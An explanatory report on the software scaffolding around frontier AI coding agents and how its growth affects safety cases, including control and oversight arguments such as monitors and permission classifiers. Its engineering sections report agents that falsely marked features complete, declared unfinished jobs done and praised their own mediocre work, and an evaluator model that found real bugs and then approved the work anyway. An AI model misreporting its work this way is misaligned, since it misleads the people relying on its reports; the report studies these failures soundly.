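# Why the Software Around Frontier AI Models Keeps Growing, and Whether Safety Cases Survive It

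## What scaffolding and safety cases are

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Most of them are large language models, programs that take in text (and often images) and produce more text. People seldom use one on its own. They use it through scaffolding, which is all the software around a model that turns its outputs into work. Scaffolding assembles the model's instructions, runs tools, keeps notes from one session to the next and holds back actions that need a person's approval. Software companies often call it a "harness". A trained, released model that someone calls directly, with no scaffold, is a bare model. (The similar term "base model" means something else in machine learning, namely a model before its later training.)

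A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation write them, and researchers, governments and AI developers have begun to adapt them to frontier AI. One difficulty is that the software around an AI model can change at any time while the model itself stays the same.

### A coding task from prompt to result

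*How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, gives an example of how a scaffold works, in which a user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The file auth.ts holds program code, presumably for logging users in, and the tests are small programs that check whether this code works.

The model receives much more than those six words. The scaffold puts them at the end of a longer text, the prompt, which also contains standing instructions (the system prompt) and a list of available tools. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex inserts its rules on file and network access, any instructions the user has saved, and the name of the folder it is working in before the user's message.

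A tool is an action that the scaffold offers the model, with a fixed name and a fixed format for its inputs. The model cannot run anything itself. Its first output is text requesting the tool Bash, which runs commands, with the command "npm test". The scaffold reads the request, runs the command, adds the result (three failures) to the conversation and sends it all back to the model. In the second turn, the model requests the contents of auth.ts and its test file. In the third, it requests an edit to auth.ts and another test run, and the three failing tests now pass. The fourth output is a sentence reporting the fix, with no tool request, so the scaffold stops. In this cycle, called the agent loop, the model chooses an action, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result.

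Valente (2026) explains in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* that language models are stateless. They retain nothing between turns, so the scaffold has to resend the relevant history with every request. If each step adds about k words, the nth request carries about nk words, and the total over n steps is roughly kn²/2. Bolin acknowledges this quadratic growth in Codex. Reusing the computation for the unchanged opening of the prompt keeps the total computation closer to linear.

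The history can only grow so long, because every model has a context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at one time. Four turns over one file would come nowhere near filling it, but a job with hundreds of tool calls, such as fixing a bug that runs through fifty files, can. As the window fills, Claude Code replaces the older part of the session with a summary and continues from there, which developers call compaction. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of 13 coding agents, found only one with no such mechanism, mini-swe-agent, which crashes when the window overflows.

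Anthropic warns that compaction may drop specific instructions from early in a conversation. A user who wrote "leave the database alone" in the first message cannot count on that sentence still being in the prompt two hours later. Users can put lasting rules in a project file, CLAUDE.md, which the scaffold supplies again after each compaction.

The fifty-file version of the job would probably also need other layers, such as retrieval and planning. Retrieval means searching a body of text too large for the prompt, such as a code base, a set of documents or the web, and adding the relevant passages to the context window. If the user had written only "fix the authentication bug", the work would have started with retrieval to find the right files. Planning can be as simple as keeping a list. Codex, for example, has a tool that lets the model write down the steps of a task and revise them as it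 works.

A subagent is a separate model call or loop to which a main agent hands part of a task, such as finding which other files use the login code. In Claude Code, a subagent normally starts with a fresh conversation, does its own searching and reading, and returns only its final answer. This adds a short summary to the main agent's context instead of the full text of the files the subagent read. Five of the 13 agents in *Inside the Scaffold* can start subagents explicitly.

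Finally, persistent memory consists of notes or records that a scaffold keeps and shows to the model in later sessions. If the user had to correct the model about how this project runs its tests, Claude Code can save the correction as a note. According to Anthropic's Claude Code glossary, the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index to these notes load at the start of every session. So if the user types the same six words next month, the same model may well start from a different prompt.

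### Layers that extend a model and layers that restrict it

Tools, memory, retrieval, planning and subagents all extend what a model can do. Tools make the largest qualitative difference, because without them the model "can only respond with text", according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Raschka argues that the leading models are so close in ability that the scaffold often determines which one works better. This is the opinion of someone who builds such agents, and it needs to be tested by measurement.

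Other layers restrict what the model can do or record what it does. The account of the coding task left out one of these layers, permissions. Before "npm test" ran, the scaffold checked whether the command was allowed to run. Permissions are the rules that decide which tool requests go ahead, which need a person's approval and which the scaffold refuses. Raschka's own small agent checks whether the tool exists, whether the request's details are valid, whether the user has to approve it and whether the file is inside the project folder. Claude Code lets users write their own rules. It checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches.

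After a refusal, the loop continues. The model receives the rejection as if it were the tool's result, and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. The checker may be another model rather than a person. In recent versions of Claude Code, interactive terminal sessions start by default in a mode where a second model, a classifier, reviews most actions and blocks the ones it rates as risky.

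A sandbox restricts which parts of the file system and network a command can reach. It may not cover every tool. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to Codex's own command tool. Tools that a user connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI products to outside services, need their own protections.

Logs are the records of a session. Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a file. It also copies any file before editing it, so the user can restore the earlier version. Anthropic points out that these local copies cannot undo a change to a remote database.

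The two groups overlap somewhat. In Claude Code's plan mode, the model researches a task and proposes changes, but the scaffold stops it from editing source files until the user approves, so the mode is both a planning aid and a permission. Loosening a permission can also widen a system's reach as much as adding a tool would. If two agents have the same model and tools but only one must wait for approval before every command, the other can do far more work and damage when left alone overnight.

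### The parts of a safety case

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes its definition of a safety case from a British defence standard, which requires a compelling argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides such a case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and sketches what each might contain for a current AI system.

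The objectives define what "safe enough" means. In the sketch, the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. The arguments break that objective into smaller claims that together imply it. The evidence supports those claims, and may include test results, expert judgement or reports from outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

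Scope means the conditions under which the case is meant to hold. Buhl and colleagues want the scope to specify the system and its deployment in detail, which later changes the case still covers, which require a new case, and any other limits, such as an expiry date. Their sketch allows for one year of expected improvement from scaffolding and prompting, plus a margin for further training. Once developments exceed that buffer, the developer must prepare a new case.

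Critics in the older industries object that safety cases can create a false sense of assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

### Kinds of safety argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a robber who will not steal a diamond to explain the main kinds of argument. One possible reason is that the robber is an infant. This is an inability argument, the claim that a system is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing. To support it, testers give the AI system harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, such as basic questions about bioweapon development, and show that it fails them even after extra training on worked solutions.

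With this sort of evidence, a single success can show that a model has a capability, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance in a test, through prompts, tools, scaffold and computing budget.

A safety case can also argue that constraints on a system prevent it from causing harm, which Clymer and colleagues call control. This report divides control into two kinds of argument. A safeguard argument claims that a system is safe because filters, refusals or access limits stop misuse. For example, a filter might block instructions for growing a dangerous virus. An oversight argument claims that a system is safe because harmful actions would be noticed and stopped. For example, a monitor might read every command a coding agent issues and halt the session when one of them copies passwords. This division doesn't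 exactly match the original scheme, because Clymer and colleagues count a model's own resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its refusals) as trustworthiness rather than control.

A trustworthiness argument claims that a system is safe because it would not choose to cause the harm even if it could, like a robber who is able to steal the diamond but does not. For example, a coding agent might hold an administrator's password, and its developer might argue from a wide range of tests that the agent never uses it outside its task. Clymer and colleagues add deference, in which evaluators believe AI advisers they have found credible, as someone might believe the head of a security firm who says the diamond is secure.

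They expect developers to rely on inability first and move to the other arguments as systems grow more powerful. That move has begun. Buhl and colleagues observed in 2024 that system cards, in which labs report how they tested a model or product and what they found, arguably already made inability arguments. At about the same time, AISI judged that existing models lacked the capabilities for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, and that capability tests were therefore enough. By July 2026, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) had reported in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that AI had surpassed PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of biological and chemical misuse. Developers can therefore rely less on inability arguments than before, at least for misuse.

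### Models and systems

Each of these arguments must specify whether it is about the model or the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a model as a program that may form the core of larger AI systems, and capabilities as what something can do "in specific conditions". The scaffold supplies many of those conditions. A bare language model cannot send an email, but a product that gives it an email tool can. A scaffold can also block what the model would otherwise do. For example, a model may describe a cyberattack when someone calls it directly, while a product built on it filters out the answer. Because a claim about the model may not hold for the system, a developer who wants to use tests of the model to argue that the system is safe needs a further premise about what the scaffold adds and takes away.

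Writers on safety cases draw the boundary of the system in different places. Clymer and colleagues include AI models, other software and people, including the contractors who review flagged outputs, in a "macrosystem". The sample case in Buhl and colleagues describes the system mainly by its training, access rules and monitoring. Scaffolding appears only among that case's assumptions, as a source of future capability.

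The boundary also moves. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that traditional safety cases rely on well-specified boundaries and stable architectures, whereas an AI system's risks change with further training, scaffolding and the setting in which it is used. Often no single organisation controls the whole system. The firm that trains a model may change it without telling the companies that build products on it, and it cannot foresee every scaffold those companies will write.

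The loop at the centre of an AI agent is very short. In Ark, a coding agent Valente built for teaching, it takes up 18 of the program's 1,471 lines, and open-source agents meant for daily use have grown far larger. Why does so much software build up around such a short loop, even as the models improve? And when a developer has tested only the bare model, or has tested it inside an earlier scaffold, how much of the safety argument still holds for the system people are using now?

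## What agent frameworks added and removed, 2022 to 2026

Developers have kept adding software around the agent loop since it appeared in 2022, and have sometimes removed some of it. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) compared the source code of eleven agents in *Harness Engineering*, from a research program of about 100 lines to Codex, which has more than a million. They had already examined eight of these agents in April 2026, so they could also measure how those eight had changed by July.

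### From ReAct to Codex

The loop began as a prompting method called ReAct, which appeared in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT. The prompt told the model to write a line of reasoning before each action. All eleven agents still run some version of this loop. Models once needed a prompt to follow it, but *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (McAteer, 2026) points out that developers now train models to use tools.

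LangChain, a framework, added ready-made parts that developers can import instead of writing their own loop, tool list or memory store. Barbaste and colleagues searched roughly four million lines of code from coding agents for LangChain and a dozen similar frameworks, and found none in the code that runs the agents. They had expected to find some, and spent weeks looking for exceptions. LangChain's makers have since released their own agent, Deep Agents, with planning, subagents and a file system. Outside coding, developers have kept investing in frameworks.

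In spring 2023 two open-source projects, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, let the model choose its own tasks to reach a goal set by the user. McAteer attributes their poor reliability to compounding errors. If each step succeeds with probability 0.95, a 20-step task succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that no later step repairs an earlier mistake, so an agent that runs tests and corrects its errors can do better.

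The tools that became popular next, such as Cursor and GitHub's Copilot, kept a person in charge of the loop. An early version of the coding agent Devin gave control back to the model and succeeded at only about 15% of its tasks in a test by the company Answer.AI. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that AutoGPT survives as a platform for building custom agents.

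SWE-agent, a 2024 research system that fixes bugs, changed the tools instead of the degree of control. Its designers gave the model commands for viewing and editing files that were suited to language models, and called this an agent-computer interface. Guo and colleagues credit SWE-agent with the first experimental evidence that such an interface matters when the model stays the same. Commercial and open-source developers took the idea further. For instance, the coding agent Aider has 13 formats in which a model can write an edit, and picks one to suit the model. SWE-agent's own successor, mini-SWE-agent, dropped the special commands and offers only Bash.

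Agentless, another 2024 project, removed the loop. Ordinary code ran three stages in a fixed order: locating the fault, writing a repair and checking it. Agentless was competitive with looping agents on one set of bug-fixing tasks, but none of the eleven agents works this way. Developers who wanted a simpler scaffold generally kept the loop and cut the software around it.

In November 2024 Anthropic released MCP, an open standard for connecting agents to outside services. The owner of a service writes one program, an MCP server, that lists the available tools and the inputs each one takes. Any agent that supports MCP can show that list to its model and pass the model's requests to the server. Ten agents and fifty services could need as many as 500 separate connectors without a standard, but with MCP they need 60 programs, one for each agent and each service.

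Eight of the eleven agents support MCP, including all four from model developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral). Its success created a new problem, because every tool description takes up room in the context window. Claude Code therefore leaves the full descriptions out until the model searches for them. In a sample session in Anthropic's documentation, the deferred MCP tools take up 120 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). MCP also lets users connect tools that the agent's developer has never tested.

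Claude Code came out on 24 February 2025, with a general release on 22 May, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026). It ran in a terminal and let the model run Bash commands and access files. McAteer credits it with returning control of the loop to the model at the right moment, by replacing human approval of every change with permission rules. The change was probably more gradual. In Willison's *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026), Cat Wu, who works on the product, recalled reading every permission request very carefully at first, and often refusing.

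OpenAI released its command-line agent, Codex, in April 2025 and publishes the source code. *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents* (Noles, 2026) recounts that by October 2025 OpenAI was describing a model, GPT-5-Codex, that it had trained specifically for this scaffold. From then on, the scaffold was part of how OpenAI trained the model as well as how people used it.

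### Memory, skills and teams of agents

Claude Code at first relied on users to maintain its persistent memory by pressing the # key to save notes to the project file. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes the switch to automatic notes. In Codex, a background subagent extracts notes from past sessions and merges them. Google's Gemini CLI puts such notes in an inbox for the user to review. Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works in Slack, remembers preferences for a whole team, so an instruction from one person can affect what the agent does for another.

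A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a particular kind of job such as reviewing code. The scaffold normally shows the model only a short description of each skill and loads the rest when the model needs it. Nine of the eleven agents support skills, and eight support MCP. Four can fetch skills from online registries. Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, also writes new skills from tasks it has completed and later revises them.

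Nine of the eleven can run subagents, though some need an extension or a changed setting. In June 2026 the software company Databricks introduced Omnigent, a program that runs other companies' agents. In its main example, Claude Code plans the work, agents from several vendors write the code, and the instructions require a different vendor's agent to review each result. Omnigent has about a million lines of its own code, but none for editing files, which it leaves to the agents it runs.

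Features like these tend to spread to competing products within months, partly through copying. Two of the four agents built by model developers had a plan mode in April 2026, and all four had one in July. Codex adopted Claude Code's names for hooks (points in the loop where users can insert their own checks) and can import a user's Claude Code sessions and settings.

### Growing code, shrinking prompts

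*Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) compared successive versions of Claude Code and found a cut in the instructions sent to the model. Anthropic reported a much larger cut in July 2026. The software itself grew over roughly the same period.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, lines of code | 621,000 (April 2026) | about 1.12 million (July 2026) | +80% | Barbaste and colleagues |
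| Mistral Vibe, lines of code | 35,600 (April 2026) | 63,000 (July 2026) | +77% | Barbaste and colleagues |
| Claude Code, lines of system prompt | 188 (version 1.x) | 169 (version 2.0, September 2025) | −10% | *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* |
| Claude Code, lines of tool descriptions | 869 (version 1.x) | 851 (version 2.0, September 2025) | −2% | *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* |
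| Claude Code, system prompt for the newest models | full prompt | reduced prompt (July 2026) | more than −80% | Anthropic |

The code counts are approximate and cover a single quarter, so they cannot establish a long-run growth rate. Not every project grew like this. Aider, one of the first coding agents, received only 18 commits (saved sets of changes) in the same three months. But the additions to Codex were substantial, including persistent memory, a model that reviews approval requests, a plugin marketplace and real-time voice.

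Some of this growth may have happened because code has become faster to write. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed 7,524 changes that developers merged into Codex between April 2025 and June 2026, using three AI models to estimate how long each would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Among 41 core contributors, the share of working days with more than 24 hours' worth of such work rose from 2.0% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8.2% a year later. The estimates are rough, since on a typical change the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest, and they measure effort rather than the amount of code. Still, if each engineer can produce more code in a day, a scaffold can keep growing even when the need for new layers has stayed the same.

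### The Claude Code source exposure

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, which it normally keeps private. Version 2.1.88 included a source map, a file that links the compressed program users run to the original code, and the map pointed to an archive of the whole code base. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, reported around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. Anthropic confirmed the leak and blamed a human error in packaging. The archive did not contain the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025.

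Olson (2026), in *The Claude Code leak in four charts*, counted 512,664 lines across 1,884 files in one of the copies that spread online. The largest folder holds general utilities, at about 180,000 lines (35%). The tools take up about 50,800 lines (10%). Hooks, links to code editors and the command-line entry point account for another 44,000 (9%). Other large folders contain code that draws the terminal interface or connects services. The copy also includes an unreleased game in which users collect creatures of eighteen species.

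*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) cites an analysis that classed about 1.6% of the code as AI decision logic, which would be roughly 8,200 of Olson's lines. That figure is too low as an estimate of the code that affects how the agent behaves, because the other 98.4% includes context management, tool orchestration and safety controls. Some code, such as the code that colours the terminal, makes no difference to the model's reasoning, but a compaction routine can remove an instruction the model needed.

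As a rough comparison, about three-fifths of the non-test code in the open-source agent OpenCode consists of terminal, web and desktop programs for users and a kit for developers. Claude Code's share may differ, because OpenCode's design puts unusual weight on such programs. Interface and plumbing very likely make up most of Claude Code too, but folder names are too general to give an exact figure, since a folder called "utilities" could hold anything from date formatting to permission checks.

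The model's instructions are scattered through this code. *How Claude Code Builds a System Prompt* (2026) used the exposed source to map how the scaffold assembles the system prompt, which has some parts that are always present and others that appear only under certain conditions. *Claude Code System Prompts*, a list by the software company Piebald, catalogs pieces of text from the released product, including those for tools, subagents and background jobs as well as the main prompt. It grew from 350 to 515 entries in June 2026, mainly because Piebald found more of the text that already existed.

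### Smaller scaffolds

Mini-SWE-agent, from researchers at Princeton and Stanford, has one tool and stores the whole conversation in a simple list. Its reported scores on a standard bug-fixing test are in the same range as those of far larger products, though with different models. The agent itself takes up about 100 lines, but the repository has around 5,000, and the program relies on a separate library, LiteLLM, to communicate with models.

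Pi, another open-source agent, has seven tools and leaves subagents, plan mode and sandboxing to extensions. Its developers also chose ordinary command-line programs over MCP. Even so, Pi has about 100,000 lines of code, largely because it supports 35 model providers, each with its own quirks.

Tool counts among the eleven range from one in mini-SWE-agent to about 40 in Claude Code and more than 100 in OpenClaw, a personal assistant that works through messaging apps. *Agent Harness for Large Language Model Agents* (2026), a survey of more than a hundred papers and industry reports, concludes that removing tools often improves performance more than adding them. Some developers add new functions without adding dedicated tools. Gemini CLI, for example, has no tool for saving memories, so its model edits a memory file with the same commands it uses on any other file. Anthropic has instead added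 tools to Claude Code while showing the model fewer of their descriptions at the start.

Anthropic cut much of the prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. It replaced an instruction to write no code comments by default with one to match the style of the surrounding code. It also removed examples because it found that they narrowed what newer models would try.

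Part of the text moved elsewhere, however. Instructions for reviewing and verifying code became skills, and advice on using tools went into the tool descriptions. Wu told Willison that the older models still need the full prompt, so Claude Code now has a different system prompt for each model. A session with a new model starts with much less text, but the developers have more versions to maintain.

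OpenAI made a similar change in Codex. The prompt for GPT-5.2 included a rule against committing code. The prompt for GPT-5.5 doesn't, and a software setting controls commits instead. Barbaste and colleagues see this as part of a wider shift in which developers move rules from the prompt into configuration that the software enforces. Control can therefore stay as strict, or become stricter, when the prompt gets shorter, because a model may overlook an instruction but cannot run a command that the scaffold blocks.

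### Whether models absorb the scaffold

*Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* predicted in May 2026 that the next generation of models would absorb almost all scaffold code. In August, McAteer used a similar idea to explain the whole period as a cycle. Developers train a model inside a scaffold, the model learns to do part of the scaffold's job, and engineers delete that part. The cycle then repeats with something the model still cannot do. McAteer proposes measuring progress by how much of the scaffold engineers can delete without losing capability.

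The history of prompts fits this account well. Developers no longer need a prompt to get a model to follow the ReAct loop. When Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0 with a new model, it removed some instructions that had corrected earlier models' mistakes. The July 2026 cut was much larger, and Anthropic explicitly attributes it to newer models' better judgement.

The rest of the software fits less well. One of McAteer's main examples is compaction, because OpenAI described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as the first model "natively trained" to use it to work across several context windows. Yet Codex and most of the other agents still had compaction software in July 2026. Training seems to have made the model better at working with this software without making the software unnecessary. McAteer also cites a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol did far better once OpenAI added compaction and kept the model's earlier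 reasoning, which is evidence that a scaffold still helps a recent model.

McAteer expects models to take over memory, tool selection and the coordination of several agents next. That had not happened by the summer of 2026, and developers were still adding software for all three in the first half of the year. This does not refute the forecast, because a layer of software may well grow before it becomes redundant.

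McAteer also expects permissions, identity and trust to remain, arguing that a permission is no longer a permission if only the model enforces it on itself. Guo and colleagues reach a similar position from the research literature. They write that developers increasingly train planning, tool use and error recovery into models, and conclude that this changes how the work is divided between model and scaffold but does not eliminate the scaffold.

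The chronology alone doesn't show which of the two made agents better. McAteer quotes Lukasz Kaiser, a co-inventor of the architecture behind today's language models, on the jump in agents' abilities around Christmas 2025. Kaiser found the cause hard to identify because the scaffold, the later stages of training and the underlying models had all changed at about the same time.

### Which layers grew, and what a line count misses

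Between 2022 and 2026, the clearest growth was in persistent memory, skills, subagents and connections to outside services. Some of the layers that restrict agents also grew. Codex now combines written rules, a model that reviews approval requests and a sandbox for each of three operating systems. By Piebald's count, Claude Code's instructions for the model that monitors the agent's actions ran to about 16,650 tokens in June 2026, compared with 575 for Explore, a subagent that searches code. But four of the eleven agents have no sandbox of their own. One of these, OpenCode, has around half a million lines of code, so a large scaffold does not necessarily contain its agent well.

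Written instructions and examples were the main things that shrank, at least for the newest models. Imported frameworks were never widely adopted in these coding agents, and fixed pipelines such as Agentless did not replace the loop. Retrieval has stayed simple. The agents mostly use keyword search and ordinary file commands, which need no index that goes out of date whenever someone edits a file. None of the eleven agents searches code by embedding, a method many other AI applications use, which converts passages into lists of numbers and finds those with similar meanings.

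A line count doesn't show most of these differences. It counts a voice feature and a permission check the same way, and it varies with the programming language and how much a project relies on outside libraries. It includes features the developer has switched off, but omits the skills, project files and MCP servers that users add later, any of which can change what the agent does.

Some changes add no lines to the program on a user's computer. Codex downloads its system prompts and its settings for reasoning and subagents from OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI can change them without releasing a new version. A safety case that identified the system only by its model and software version would not reflect such changes.

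## Why developers add layers: engineering reports, leaderboards and product plans

### The arithmetic of long tasks

With 95% reliability per step, as in the earlier AutoGPT example, an agent completes only about 36% of 20-step tasks. Suppose a developer now adds a checker to the scaffold. It catches 80% of errors, never rejects correct work, and gives the model one more try at any step it rejects. Out of 100 steps, 95 succeed at once. The checker catches four of the five failures, and the second try repairs 95% of those four. The success rate per step is then

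0.95 + (0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.988

and the success rate for the whole task is 0.988²⁰, or about 79%. The model is the same as before, but it finishes more than twice as many tasks.

The gain depends on how many errors the checker catches and how often the retry succeeds. If the checker catches only 20% of errors, the task succeeds 44% of the time. If it catches 80% but the model repeats its mistake on half of the retries, the task succeeds 54% of the time. The checker also has to inspect all 20 steps, so if an inspection costs as much as a step, the total cost roughly doubles.

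The checker helps a better model less on tasks of the same length. A model that gets 99.5% of steps right finishes 90% of 20-step tasks alone and 98% with the checker. But people tend to give better models longer tasks. Over 200 steps, the same model succeeds 37% of the time alone and 82% of the time with the checker, almost the same as the weaker model over 20 steps. So whether a layer becomes redundant depends on whether tasks get longer as fast as error rates fall.

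The steps in real work differ and often depend on one another, and developers rarely know the error rate of each step. But their engineering reports do describe which failures led them to add which layers.

### Anthropic's scaffolds for work that takes hours

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes what went wrong when engineers asked an agent to build a copy of claude.ai, the company's chat website, over many sessions. The agent used Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude Agent SDK, which gives outside developers the machinery of Claude Code. It tried to build the whole site at once and ran out of context partway through a feature, even though compaction should in theory have let it work indefinitely. In the next session, it had to guess what had happened. Later in the project, the agent would start a new session, see that some features were already built, and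 declare the job finished. It also marked features as complete when they did not work from start to finish, and lost time working out how to run the application.

The engineers responded to each failure with an addition. A first session, the "initializer", wrote a start-up script, a progress log and a list of more than 200 features, all marked as failing. For every later session, the engineers instructed the model to read the log, choose one feature, test it in a browser, save the code and update the log. They stored the feature list as JSON, a structured data format, because the model was less likely to wrongly overwrite JSON than an ordinary text document. The initializer and the later coding agent shared a system prompt and tools and differed only in their opening instructions, so much of the new layer was text and files. Anthropic calls the improvement from browser testing dramatic but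 gives no success rates.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also began to wrap up work early as it approached what it took to be the end of its context window, a problem sometimes called "context anxiety". *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) explains that compaction was not enough because it continued the same session with a shortened history, so the behaviour could continue too. The engineers therefore added context resets, in which the scaffold cleared the window and started a new session with a file describing the state of the work and the next steps. This solved the problem but used more tokens, added delay and required coordinating code. Opus 4.5 largely stopped wrapping up early, so Rajasekaran, who works at Anthropic, dropped the resets and went back to compaction.

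Anthropic's staff give different dates for this change. In their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Prabaker and Wilson (2026) said that Opus 4.5 had context anxiety and Opus 4.6 did not. The company's written posts agree on the earlier date, which is probably right, but the disagreement is a reason to be cautious about informal accounts of which model needed which layer.

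Rajasekaran's next scaffold dealt with self-assessment. Agents that grade their own work tend to praise it, even when a person can easily see that it is mediocre. In the calculation above, a model that checks itself is a checker that catches few errors. Rajasekaran found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work. The evaluator was also a language model, and it too was lenient at first. In early runs it found real bugs, then reasoned that they were unimportant and approved the work. Rajasekaran read its logs and rewrote its prompt several times before its grades were reasonable.

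The finished scaffold had three agents. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. A generator wrote the code in "sprints", one feature at a time. An evaluator then clicked through the running application in a browser, as a user would, and graded it on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade fell below a fixed threshold, the sprint failed and the generator received a list of faults. Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator exchanged files until they agreed on what would count as finished.

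Rajasekaran asked Opus 4.5 for a program that lets people make retro video games, first with a single agent and then with the full scaffold. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the full scaffold took six hours and cost $200. The single agent's program looked reasonable at first, but the characters in its games did not respond to input. The full scaffold's program produced a playable game with some faults, such as a wall that the player could not jump past. The evaluator's reports were specific enough for the generator to act on. In one case, the evaluator found that a tool for filling a rectangle placed tiles only where the user started and stopped dragging.

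This comparison used one request, and the scaffold's designer judged the results. Besides adding a checker, the full scaffold used a planner that expanded the request into a specification with 16 features, and it spent far more money. A single agent with $200 to spend on repeated attempts would have been a closer comparison.

### Taking layers out again

The scaffold was slow and expensive, so Rajasekaran tried to simplify it. In the first attempt, Rajasekaran cut it back radically and tried some new ideas, but could not match the original results and found it hard to tell which parts had mattered or how. If the engineer who designed a scaffold cannot say which parts its performance depends on, an outside reviewer is unlikely to do better by reading the code.

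Rajasekaran then removed one part at a time and looked at the effect. This method is more careful, but it can miss layers that guard against the same failure, because removing either one may make no visible difference even though removing both would. Testing every combination would reveal such overlaps, but ten optional parts allow 1,024 combinations. At $125 a run, running each once would cost $128,000.

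Anthropic released Opus 4.6 during this work, and Rajasekaran removed the sprints because the new model could build coherently for more than two hours without them. Rajasekaran kept the planner, because without it the generator started coding immediately and produced an application with fewer features. The evaluator also stayed, but it now inspected a whole build at once. It was an unnecessary expense on tasks that Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone, but it still found real faults in work at the edge of the model's ability.

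In a test, the reduced scaffold built a music production program that runs in a browser, which took 3 hours 50 minutes and cost $124.70. After the first round of building, the evaluator reported that users could not drag clips along the timeline, and after the second, that the record button did not record anything. Its three inspections cost $10.39, and the building work that followed the first two cost another $42.77, so checking and repair made up about 43% of the bill. The total was lower than the $200 for the game maker, but the tasks were different, so the figures do not measure what simplification saved. Although the aim was to simplify the scaffold, Rajasekaran had also added instructions for building AI features into applications, a subject that the model's training data covered thinly.

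Drawing on this experience, Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) advises developers to keep asking what they can stop doing, because leftover parts of a scaffold can hold a newer model back. Context resets, for example, had become "dead weight".

The same article reports that stronger models made better use of a layer. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% regardless of its compaction budget. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Anthropic also gave models a folder for notes while they played a Pokémon game. After 14,000 steps, Sonnet 3.5 had 31 files, two of them almost identical, and had got only as far as the game's second town. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had ten organised files, including a list of lessons from its own failures, and had won three of the badges that mark progress in the game. Better models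 would have done better anyway, so these figures do not isolate the value of compaction or memory, but they help explain why Anthropic kept both and discarded resets and sprints.

Rajasekaran concluded that the range of interesting scaffolds "doesn't shrink as models improve" but moves. This agrees with the arithmetic of longer tasks, though it comes from someone whose job is to design scaffolds.

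### Building software with Codex

OpenAI engineers had a similar experience on a much larger project, which Lopopolo (2026) describes in *Harness engineering: leveraging Codex in an agent-first world*. The team started with an empty repository in August 2025 and a rule that Codex would write every line. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines of code. The team, which grew from three engineers to seven, had merged roughly 1,500 sets of changes, and hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product.

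Progress was slow at first. Lopopolo attributes this to missing tools and structure around the agent, not to Codex's abilities. Whenever Codex failed, the engineers asked what it lacked and had Codex build that. They made it possible for Codex to start a separate copy of the application for each change, so it could reproduce a bug and test the fix. They also connected it to logs, performance measurements and a browser's developer tools. Codex could then check whether it had met an instruction to keep start-up time under 800 milliseconds.

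Some of these layers needed further layers to maintain them. The team first put all its guidance into one long instruction file, which crowded out the task and soon went out of date. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to a folder of documents. Automatic checks now test whether those documents are current and correctly linked, and an agent regularly looks for outdated ones and proposes corrections.

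Code quality followed the same course. Codex copied weak patterns already in the repository, and the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They then wrote their preferences down as rules and set background agents to find and repair violations. They also wrote programs that check the code's structure, with error messages that include instructions for Codex to fix each problem.

These layers are in the team's own project, so a count of Codex's source code would not include them. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long, but no second team did this for comparison. Lopopolo also warns that the agent's ability to take a feature from request to release depends heavily on this repository and may not transfer to other repositories without similar investment.

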